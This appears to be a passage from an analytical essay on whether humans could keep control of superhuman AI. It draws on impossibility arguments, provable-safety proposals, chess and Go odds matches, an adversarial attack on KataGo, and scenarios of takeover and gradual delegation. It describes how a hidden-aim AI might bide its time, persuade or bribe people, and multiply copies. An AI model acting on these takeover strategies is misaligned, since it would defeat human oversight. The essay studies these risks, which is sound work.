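Yampolskiy's argument from ignorance, which resembles Aguirre's, is more substantial. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article by Tamlyn Hunt in Scientific American, summarises his argument that people have no hope of controlling something much more intelligent than today's AI, because they cannot explain or reliably predict even today's AI. Verification is subject to the limits described above. Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. A theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby implies that the best simple regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but people cannot model a superintelligence.

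Each of these limits is narrower than the conclusion that control cannot be guaranteed. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that present AI is hard to explain because of how developers build neural networks, and proposes a different design. If that is right, the difficulty comes from current methods and could change. People can also predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it, as with Deep Blue. The theorem about regulators concerns the best possible regulator, but people may be content with a cruder one, such as a bank vault.

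The best objection is to the standard of certainty. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, as saying that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy's evidence does not cover every design. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that some kinds of partial control are likely to be possible, but replies that partial safety isn't enough when the stakes are existential. That may be a good reason not to build the system, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from the mathematics. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, but neither number comes from his impossibility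 results.

### Rudnick's argument from definitions

*On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible by definition. A superintelligence is more intelligent than every human. Controlling it requires limiting what it can do, and Rudnick claims that only someone at least as intelligent as it is can do that. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

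The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on the premise that limiting a superintelligence takes equal intelligence. Rudnick accepts that the same premise is false for other creatures. For example, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no brain, takes over an ant's muscles and makes it bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows and infects more ants. He restricts the premise to superintelligences and suggests that limiting an agent might require equal intelligence once the agent passes some threshold. This excludes the known counterexamples, but he offers little independent evidence that the threshold exists.

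Rudnick's main support is a comparison with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and he thinks a contest with a superintelligence would be similar, with the laws of physics as its only rules. But he also says a person might beat AlphaZero by cheating, either by taking days over each move while the program had minutes or by using a stronger computer. A head start includes extra time and the help of other machines, and using them would not be cheating if the laws of physics were the only rules.

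Rudnick considers the objection that people could give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and that it would keep this goal as it improved. He answers that "significant" control must last as long as the AI does, and that the AI's goals might change, if only because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in its memory. By that standard, nobody significantly controls a pocket calculator, because a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory too. The chance that a limit might one day fail shows only that control is uncertain, not that it is logically impossible.

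### Building a system together with its proof

Other researchers want to use mathematics to guarantee safety. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about a paper he had written with Steve Omohundro, Tegmark (2023) proposed making harm impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break. People would write a specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. People would use the tool only after a simple program had checked the proof.

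This approach avoids undecidability because nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. The AI has to find one useful program with a proof, and the checker rejects any program without a valid one. A weaker party can also check the work of a much stronger one. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from a fixed rule, and a valid proof is valid even if a hostile AI wrote it. Tegmark says that about 350 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker, so a person can read and understand the whole program.

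In a small early example, Tegmark and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. In a later talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports progress on "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. His group's success rates were 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Failures on these tasks waste effort but don't reduce safety, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

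Tegmark recommends that people never deploy their most powerful networks and instead use only the verified software that those networks write. People would then have the products of a superhuman AI without controlling one that acts in the world. They would still have to keep the network from acting while they trained it and while it wrote the software, and a proof about the software does not guarantee that.

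### Specifying harm and modelling the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a more general scheme that can also cover an AI acting in the world. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this assurance. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

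The specification is hard to write because "harm" is vague. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Downes's summary of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper quotes their suggestion to begin with problems that are easier to specify, such as provable cybersecurity, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". That order is sensible, and secure computers would make any AI harder to misuse, but it leaves the most important specification until last.

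Building the model is a separate difficulty. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the AI against all of them. This is cautious, but if the range includes an operator who does whatever a persuasive message tells him, very few systems that can send messages would pass.

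Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by arguing that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe in the model will stay safe over 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.9%. Over 100,000 steps, little more than a day for a system that acts once a second, that lower bound falls to about 90%. They also argue that if an AI can plan a takeover reliably, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try, not just the one plan the AI needs to succeed.

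### What more time can change

A longer head start would not make undecidable problems solvable. The halting problem was proved unsolvable in the 1930s, and another century of preparation would not produce a procedure that judges every program correctly. But none of the theorems described here rules out using that time to write better specifications and to design particular systems whose safety people can prove.

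Undecidability also can't be used to estimate the probability of losing control, since the theorem would hold whether every superhuman AI stayed under control or none did. Every checker misjudges at least one program or never finishes judging it, but the theorem doesn't establish how common such programs are or whether the AI that developers actually build is one of them.

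## How large a handicap lets a weaker player win at chess and Go

The theorems about control give no probabilities, but records of games let us estimate a weaker player's chance of winning, because players meet thousands of times under fixed rules. Chess has an old tradition of odds games, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The results show how large a lead a weaker player needs, and how that changes with the gap in skill.

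### Turning a gap in skill into a probability

Chess players measure playing strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Between equals d is 0, and the expected score is a half. A gap of 400 points leaves the weaker player 1/11, or about 9%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a gap of 2,400 leaves about one in a million.

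A casual player might have a rating of 1,100 and a master 2,200. International masters are typically around 2,400, and the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, requires 2,500. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and an estimated 3,549 for the free chess program Stockfish 14. The formula is only a rough guide when ratings are this far apart. The blogger suspects that an amateur's real chance of beating Stockfish is about the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code.

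The formula also works in reverse, converting a score into a rating gap. If a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent scores 50% when given an extra knight, the knight is worth 1,000 points to that player. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to weak overseers of strong AI systems.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He argued that there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal tested the comparison by playing Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. titotal's rating was about 1,100, roughly converted from online games, so the formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning on equal terms.

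Without its queen, Stockfish lost about 90% of the games; titotal played ten and lost one, after blundering a queen. Without two bishops, Stockfish lost about 50%, though the post describes only four games, which titotal alternately lost and won. At rook odds, titotal won about 2%, losing some 20 games in a row before a draw, then playing about 30 more before the first win. A few games at knight odds were hopeless. The two bishops made up for a gap of nearly 2,450 rating points, and the queen for about 2,800. Both numbers are imprecise because titotal played so few games, but the games do show that the handicaps turned a one-in-a-million chance of winning into a good one.

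The method was to avoid disasters and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full side has 39 points and a side without its queen has 30. If both sides then lose all their knights and bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18. The lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and the stronger player has fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook usually stays shut in its corner until late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the lead by the time the rook came out.

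The experiment refutes the general form of Miles's argument. Stockfish did not win without its queen, so a superior opponent cannot always find a way to win. There may still be good reasons to think humans would lose to a superhuman AI, but those reasons have to account for the size of the lead.

A lead is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who develops chess programs. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1,800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who started without his queen. Humanity's resources might similarly be worth much less than they look if the institutions that hold them often make mistakes.

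### Engines that play for human mistakes

Stockfish was a poor test of how well a stronger player can do with fewer pieces, because it assumes its opponent will reply perfectly. Against perfect replies, a side without its queen loses whatever it does, so Stockfish tends to choose moves that delay defeat, even where a riskier move would probably have fooled an amateur. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* is by another amateur, rated 1,300, who also beat Stockfish at queen odds. They did not expect to beat Carlsen at the same odds, and suspected that an engine trained to play with pieces missing would win easily too.

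Volunteers have since built such engines from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Ordinary engines are designed to play in a way that nobody can exploit. The odds versions of Leela play moves that a perfect opponent would punish, because people usually fail to punish them. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but gains nothing against someone who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time beats that opponent, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

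Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, describe how this works:

1. Developers train one neural network on human games, so that it plays like a person, mistakes included.
2. The odds network plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games against the human-like one, always a piece down and always on the same side. It learns both how to play with less material and how people tend to reply.
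3. During a real game, an ordinary search would soon find the opponent's best replies and plan for those. The developers freeze part of the search at the network's prediction of human play, so that it keeps looking for moves that people answer badly.
4. The rest of the search calculates normally, which prevents most blunders by the engine itself.

The resulting style works against the weaker side's best plan, which is to simplify the position. David Smerdon, a grandmaster who played an older engine, Komodo, at knight odds, agrees with titotal on this plan, and writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he did best to follow it at all costs, even when another move was objectively stronger. Leela's odds versions avoid trades, sometimes by retreating a piece to a worse square, and steer towards arrangements of pawns that people have rarely seen. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that keeping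 up the tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to give up a couple of extra pawns to maintain it.

Only some of this depends on human weaknesses. Kaufman (2025) argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that a side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because trailing 8 to 9 is better than trailing 4 to 5. His team's tests suggest that the odds engines are also clearly better than normal ones at giving odds to other programs, although the advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines than against programs that imitate people.

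People need to be much stronger players to make use of the same handicap against the new engines. When Leela Chess Zero's queen-odds version was new, the project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put that version's strength at about 1,800 on the website Lichess's rating scale, in games of moderate speed. By December 2025, according to the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even against it in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The faster games account for part of the difference. Even so, titotal's 90% against Stockfish now seems to reflect how Stockfish plays more than how large an advantage a queen is.

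Leela is probably the better guide to a superhuman AI. Such a system would by definition be good at strategy, including anticipating people's mistakes, and developers already train AI on enormous amounts of human writing. However, Leela got better at odds games through practice rather than greater general intelligence. It needed hundreds of thousands of games against a realistic imitation of its opponents, and people might be able to deny an AI some of that practice.

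### Knight, rook and queen-for-knight odds

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, played 16 games against Leela at knight odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds for each move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura won one, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He scored 12.5%, while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. By the formula, 12.5% corresponds to a gap of about 340 points, even with his extra knight.

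The match was informal, but that doesn't come close to explaining the score of 14 to 2. Nakamura had meant to play only three games, talked while he played, and kept going in the hope of a second win. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games too early and might have scored three points instead of two if he had cared only about the result.

Nakamura expected rook odds to make much more difference, but he lost that match too, with two wins, five draws and seven losses, despite having the first move in eight games. The engine ran on somewhat faster hardware, which Kaufman considers a modest help. The formula gives a gap of about 130 points for this match, so replacing the extra knight with an extra rook gained Nakamura only about 200 points. Estimates from Leela Chess Zero after the later tournament in Jerusalem put a knight at about 3 times the value of one particular pawn at the start of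 the game, a rook at about 4 times and a queen at about 8 times. The traditional value of 5 for a rook describes the end of the game, when the rook can move freely. Similarly, a resource that takes a long time to bring into use adds less to a head start than its nominal size suggests.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Several grandmasters failed, and the runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, won the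 prize by 20 to 14 after finishing the first day behind. He credited his practice against the queen-odds version in even faster games.

In a game between people, a strong player who was down a queen for a knight would normally resign. Leela often blocked the position so that the human could not make progress without giving material back, and players who won needed more than 70 moves on average. Leela's score corresponded to an official blitz rating of about 2,580. When the same version was new, the project had rated it at only about 2,250 on the Lichess scale, where ratings run higher than official ones.

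Kaufman then offered a prize for beating Leela when it played without its two knights, a handicap he considered slightly larger. Players had three minutes each, with no time added per move, and to win the prize they needed at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, had already beaten Leela convincingly at this handicap in test games that added one second per move. Kaufman still expected that winning the prize would probably take a player of Xiong's class.

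Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess engines since 1980, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make blind errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a random 2,200-rated player with half an hour, so the results are still informative about slower games. He also said that people lose partly through blunders and partly because the engine gradually outplays them. With a large enough handicap, the human starts in a winning position and the engine can win only if the human makes mistakes, but a stronger opponent strongly influences how many mistakes a person makes.

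### How much extra thinking time is worth

Whittington's objection is fair to the extent that extra thinking time can substitute for extra material. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old three-time US champion rated 2,485, won a match against Leela at knight odds and classical speed, which gives players hours to think. Leela examined 20,000 positions per move, and according to Naphth (2025), in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, Kaufman had chosen its openings partly by how well they had worked against people. A commenter in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) thought the result was close enough to make beating grandmasters at these odds a realistic near-term goal. The next month, the developers added the search that holds Leela's predictions of human play fixed.

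The most careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen people played at a chess club, which ruled out secret computer help, and prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to play seriously. Their ratings ranged from 1,900 to 2,463 and averaged 2,166. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321 under these conditions. Its rating may be somewhat higher, because many of the humans were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their official ratings.

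Leela Chess Zero also checked the players' moves with Stockfish. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. This is partly built into the measure, since a player who starts a rook ahead and keeps the lead will score highly. The losing games rarely contained an obvious blunder. The engine kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something and lost part of the lead, and then won through the human's further small errors.

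Against players in the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2,714, the same engine had won 39 blitz games at rook odds, drawn 11 and lost nine. That corresponds to a rating of 2,909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman therefore puts the difference between blitz and classical play at rook odds at about 600 Elo. By the Elo formula, a person who would break even with hours to think would score about 3% with a few minutes. The engine did not slow down for the classical games, so nearly all the extra time went to the humans. The 600-point estimate compares different groups of players. The usual estimate for the same change of speed in ordinary chess is about 500 points, so most of the effect is not specific to odds games.

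Extra time therefore helped more than the change from knight to rook odds, which gained Nakamura about 200 points. Even Kaufman, who was 78 when he described his results, generally loses to Leela at queen odds in fast blitz but generally wins slower games. This fits Wiener's concern with feedback that arrives too late to be useful. It also suggests that people who must control something more capable than themselves should try to slow it down, or make it wait for them, before they look for more resources.

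Even with more time, however, an extra rook does not guarantee a master a win. After Jerusalem, the project estimated that a person needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even at rook odds with classical time, and about 2,600 at knight odds. The second estimate is less certain because only two people played at knight odds there. For decades, chess players had thought it obvious that any master would beat any opponent who gave up a rook. They overestimated the advantage even though they had plenty of experience of the game and could see exactly how large the lead was.

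How well the humans did also depends on whether a draw counts as a success. In Jerusalem they won five of 31 games and drew eight. Leela tends to allow early draws when it is still far behind, because its settings treat the handicap as making the two sides equal. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2,080, took advantage of this by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth, in one game for over 100 moves. He drew five of his 14 blitz games at rook odds and lost the other nine. People who want to stay in control of an AI may also only need to avoid losing, but they would have to do so for as long as the AI exists, with no equivalent of the chess rule that ends a game in a draw when a position repeats.

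### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The weaker player usually gets a handicap of extra stones placed before the game begins. By one informal estimate, the open-source program KataGo could give the best players in the world three or four stones and have an even game. But people have beaten it without any handicap.

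Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and eventually won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the second program. It won by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, and then surrounding KataGo's ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it, a mistake an ordinary human player would be unlikely to make.

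The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack worked to some extent on other superhuman Go programs that the attacking program had never practised against.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others: training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on extra positions, 81% against the one trained repeatedly against attackers, and 78% against the one with a different network. Most of these attackers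 used new variations on the same encirclement.

A player can therefore be much stronger overall and still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. This supports Müller's objection to treating intelligence as one quantity. It also suggests that people could use a head start to search an AI for such weaknesses before it can resist. There are two reasons not to rely on this. The researchers found the flaw because they could play as many games as they liked against a program that did not change, whereas an AI that learned from its losses might be beaten this way only once. And if flaws like this are hard to remove even once they are known, the AI systems people use as guards will have them too, and a superhuman AI could look for them.

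### Where games mislead

Chess and Go differ from a struggle over control in at least six ways, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

- The rules are fixed. A chess player who is losing can't take another queen from the box or switch off the opponent's computer, while people could cut an AI's power or change its permissions. On the other hand, an AI could find actions that nobody had thought of as moves.
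- Both players see the whole board and know that they are playing. An AI that concealed its aims could prepare while people still thought of it as a useful tool. People can hide things as well, such as which of the AI's actions they are monitoring.
- The players alternate. However fast Leela calculates, it has to wait for its opponent to move. A fast AI in the world could act many times before anyone replied, so odds games probably underestimate the value of speed.
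- The pieces have no loyalties. A knight never changes sides, but an AI could bribe, persuade or threaten people. It might also face other AI systems that sided with humans.
- Material almost never grows. Apart from promoted pawns, each side only loses pieces, so an early lead is easy to keep. An AI might earn money, copy itself or invent new technology. People can also add to what they have, and they start with much more.
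- Players can have as many rematches as they like. David Paravyan, a strong grandmaster, played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one. At the first critical try, humans might not get a second game.

titotal thinks that hidden information, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, so humans would need far more than the 30% lead that a queen provides. But the real lead might be far larger if people caught a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal's example is a missile flying towards the AI's servers at 800 kilometres an hour, which is difficult to outwit. An AI that understood this would try not to be caught early, so the example depends on people detecting the danger in time, and chess has no equivalent of that problem.

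The odds matches also forbid help from computers, which humans would certainly use in a contest over control. Kaufman refuses to pay anyone he suspects of using an engine, and he limits his prizes to strong players because weaker ones would almost certainly have to cheat to win. An ordinary chess program on a phone, given an extra rook, would be a much harder opponent for Leela than Nakamura was. Similarly, titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one. But a player can trust a chess program completely, because it has no goals that could lead it to help Leela.

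## Whether human numbers, resources and institutions are a lasting advantage

Humanity's material lead over a new AI would be far larger than a chess player's extra queen, because the AI would own nothing at first, not even the computers it runs on. An AI that had to take the world's armies, farms and power stations by force would face a very long struggle. But people, companies and governments often hand things over voluntarily. So for each part of the lead, it matters whether an AI would have to overcome it or people would give it away.

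### What an AI would have to take and what people might give it

Eight billion people would be very hard to defeat. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal points out that people can live and fight without electricity, computers or the internet, and that they take drastic measures when seriously threatened. But nobody commands all of them, and an AI that could pay for work or give good advice would find people willing to help it. Many of those helpers would not think they had taken a side.

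Power stations, chip factories and mines need human workers. An AI that drove those workers away would soon lose its electricity, which gives people strong leverage over it. That leverage weakens with each job that people automate, and an AI does not have to capture a power station that its owners have already asked it to run. Armies would be the hardest thing to take by force, but a government that fears a rival's AI-assisted army will want one of its own, and may likewise give AI a large role in its forces before anyone knows whether the AI is trustworthy.

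The law doesn't let an AI own property, vote or sign contracts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this would put AI systems at a disadvantage in trade and politics, however clever they were. But an AI can act through a person or company that has legal rights, and people can change the law. Grace imagines persuasive AIs telling the public that they are an oppressed minority who suffer, with a constant risk that people will believe them and give them power.

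Owning the computers is probably the most valuable part of humans' head start, because an AI can't do anything unless it runs on somebody's computer. Its developers can inspect or delete it at any point before it rebels. Grace adds that AIs presumably don't need wages to motivate them, so their owners would keep the money they earn and the AIs could not gradually build up fortunes.

But owning something doesn't make you able to manage it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes a comparison by Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He must hire someone to run it until he grows up, and many adults apply because the prize is so large. He can hold interviews, set trial tasks and ask for references, but a dishonest candidate who understands what he is looking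 for can pass all of these. The child can legally dismiss the manager, but doesn't know when he should.

### Power that does not come from individual cleverness

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), doubts that one modern human could take over the Stone Age world. That person would know that antibiotics and steel exist but would probably be unable to make either, and would need to find food, learn a language and gain followers before attempting anything ambitious.

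Grace makes a similar comparison between Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge accumulated over many generations, and from banks, phones and other ways of coordinating with strangers. *Limits to Learning* makes a related point, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Crows, elephants, dolphins and apes all seem to have reached similar limits of intelligence, and humans went far beyond them despite being genetically very close to other primates. If shared culture explains much of that difference, then humans prevailed over gorillas because of their societies rather than the cleverness of individuals.

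This affects how much a somewhat superhuman AI could do alone. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace remarks that it did not become a quick job when the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. An AI twice as clever as any person would not automatically have technology twice as good, but it could earn more and so buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone.

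Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few most capable people. If no mathematician can solve a problem alone, all of them together can't either, at least when the problem doesn't divide into easier parts. The first AI to solve it would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but would have overtaken all of humanity at that task. A plan for taking power probably includes both this kind of work and work that takes many people. An AI might find a software flaw that no human team could find, and still need thousands of workers to build a factory.

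Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people within the same society. By one estimate, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage that does not put them in charge. This is rather weak evidence about superhuman AI, because people with high IQs compete against others with nearly the same abilities, cannot copy themselves, and are mostly not seeking power.

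The Stone Age examples also understate what an AI could use. Ngo's traveller has no society to work with, while an AI would start in one that already has libraries, markets and communications. Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If so, the fact that power comes from society gives AI systems an advantage, as long as society lets them take part.

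Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, build a policy on that proviso in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They argue that people should concentrate on keeping power from AI, and can do so with fairly ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and permissions limited to what a task requires. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also think businesses will mostly want this, because a badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

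The distinction is sound, but businesses have a financial reason to limit an AI only while its mistakes cost them money. Once the AI is more reliable than the people checking it, businesses have the same financial reason to remove the checks, even if nobody has established what the AI would do with more power.

Corporations already provide a partial test. Grace observes that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply almost word for word to them, since they pursue goals, seek power and can do things far beyond any individual. They cause real problems, but people generally don't expect them to end human control of the world. One reason may be that a corporation consists of people, who can resign, refuse orders or tell the police. Human staff provide this protection only as long as the corporation needs them, so one run entirely by AI would not have it.

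### How many skills a takeover needs

titotal expects early AIs to fail at conquering the world because the task is so varied. Developers remove the flaws that affect the work they want done, but have less reason to remove others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed bizarre conspiracy theories and still played superbly. titotal also thinks that any plan for world domination would include steps that nobody can calculate in advance, however intelligent they are. The AI would have to experiment, and its mistakes would give people a chance to notice.

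A reader commenting on *The bullseye framework* argued that an agent that wanted to conquer the world would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering, running large organisations and several other things, and that no human is close to the best at all of them. Another reader replied that AI doesn't specialise as people do, since GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything at once. This reader added that companies will deliberately train AI in many of these skills, because running a multinational business requires them too. The first reader accepted that a single AI might surpass all humans at everything, but still expected specialised AIs to beat it in each field.

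The requirement seems too strict. Conquerors and presidents are rarely the best engineers or accountants, and they rely on people who are. An AI could do the same by hiring experts or working with specialised AIs. titotal's argument counts against one system doing everything by itself. It also makes the loyalty of the other systems important, and that loyalty depends on whether AIs would form coalitions with each other or with humans.

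### Enough copies of a merely human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI could defeat humans without being smarter than them. Because training a large model takes far more computation than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If people then built more computers, the AIs could outnumber humans.

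Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing rapidly, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers couldn't physically touch anything on Earth. He concludes that a similar number of AIs without bodies should be alarming too.

His estimate of the number of copies is uncertain because it depends on how much computation it takes to train a human-level system. A model that reasons for a long time before each answer also uses more computation, so the same machines can run fewer copies. Several hundred million copies would equal only about 5% of the world's population. But copies of a skilled worker would not need sleep, childhood or years of education, and people could add more as fast as they could build computers.

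The comparison with another planet leaves out the most important human advantage, which is that the AIs would run on our machines. The aliens would have their own power supply, but if people recognised the danger from AIs and agreed to act, they could disconnect them. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger once AI is running companies and public services than when someone first trains a human-level system.

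Grace points out that a takeover depends on both the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it serves the AIs' own aims. If all the AIs together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million human civilisations, they probably could. Between those extremes, most AI copies might spend nearly all their time on tax returns and software, leaving little for their own aims.

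Copies of one system may also coordinate more easily than people do. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo says that a collection of copies will be aligned if the first is aligned, and misaligned if it isn't, so adding copies provides little safety. He also imagines 10,000 of the best scientists thinking 1,000 times faster, which would let them do ten million scientist-years of thinking in one year. But he grants that they would find it much harder to engage with the outside world.

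### Giving away decisions one at a time

People could also lose their lead without any attack, and not only because businesses compete. AI Impacts' page on loss of control through inferiority, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, gives a more general argument. In it, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, or just faster and cheaper. People want good decisions, so they let AI make most of them. AI may also influence decisions that nobody gave it, since it is better at managing situations. Eventually it makes most of the decisions that shape the future. Paul Christiano made the central point in 2014, writing that humans would find it increasingly difficult to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

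The main objection on the AI Impacts page is that people already use software that is far better than they are, and it doesn't generally disempower them. A driver who follows a navigation system's directions still chooses where to go. This is a good reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss of power, but the driver can also ignore the directions and find another way. Suppose instead that a hospital lets AI schedule its operations, order its drugs and check its prescriptions for fifteen years, until nobody on the staff knows how to do these things. The staff could still switch the AI off, but doing so would endanger the patients.

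In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki list this kind of dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. They describe how people could hand important authority to AI, gradually lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way to get it back. Only the last stage makes the loss permanent. People who delegate authority to AI may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

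These conditions suggest what people would have to do to preserve their lead. A hospital could keep trained staff, practise working without the AI and buy from more than one supplier. These measures cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so competing hospitals would be tempted to drop them. Ngo thinks engineers cannot build in a limit on how much control AI takes over, and that governments or regulators would have to choose one.

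Distrust might slow the process. Grace expects employers to prefer a human with good software to an AI whose values nobody understands, at least where the AI is only slightly better and trust is important. But years of reliable service would reduce that distrust, and a misaligned AI waiting for a better opportunity would also serve reliably.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

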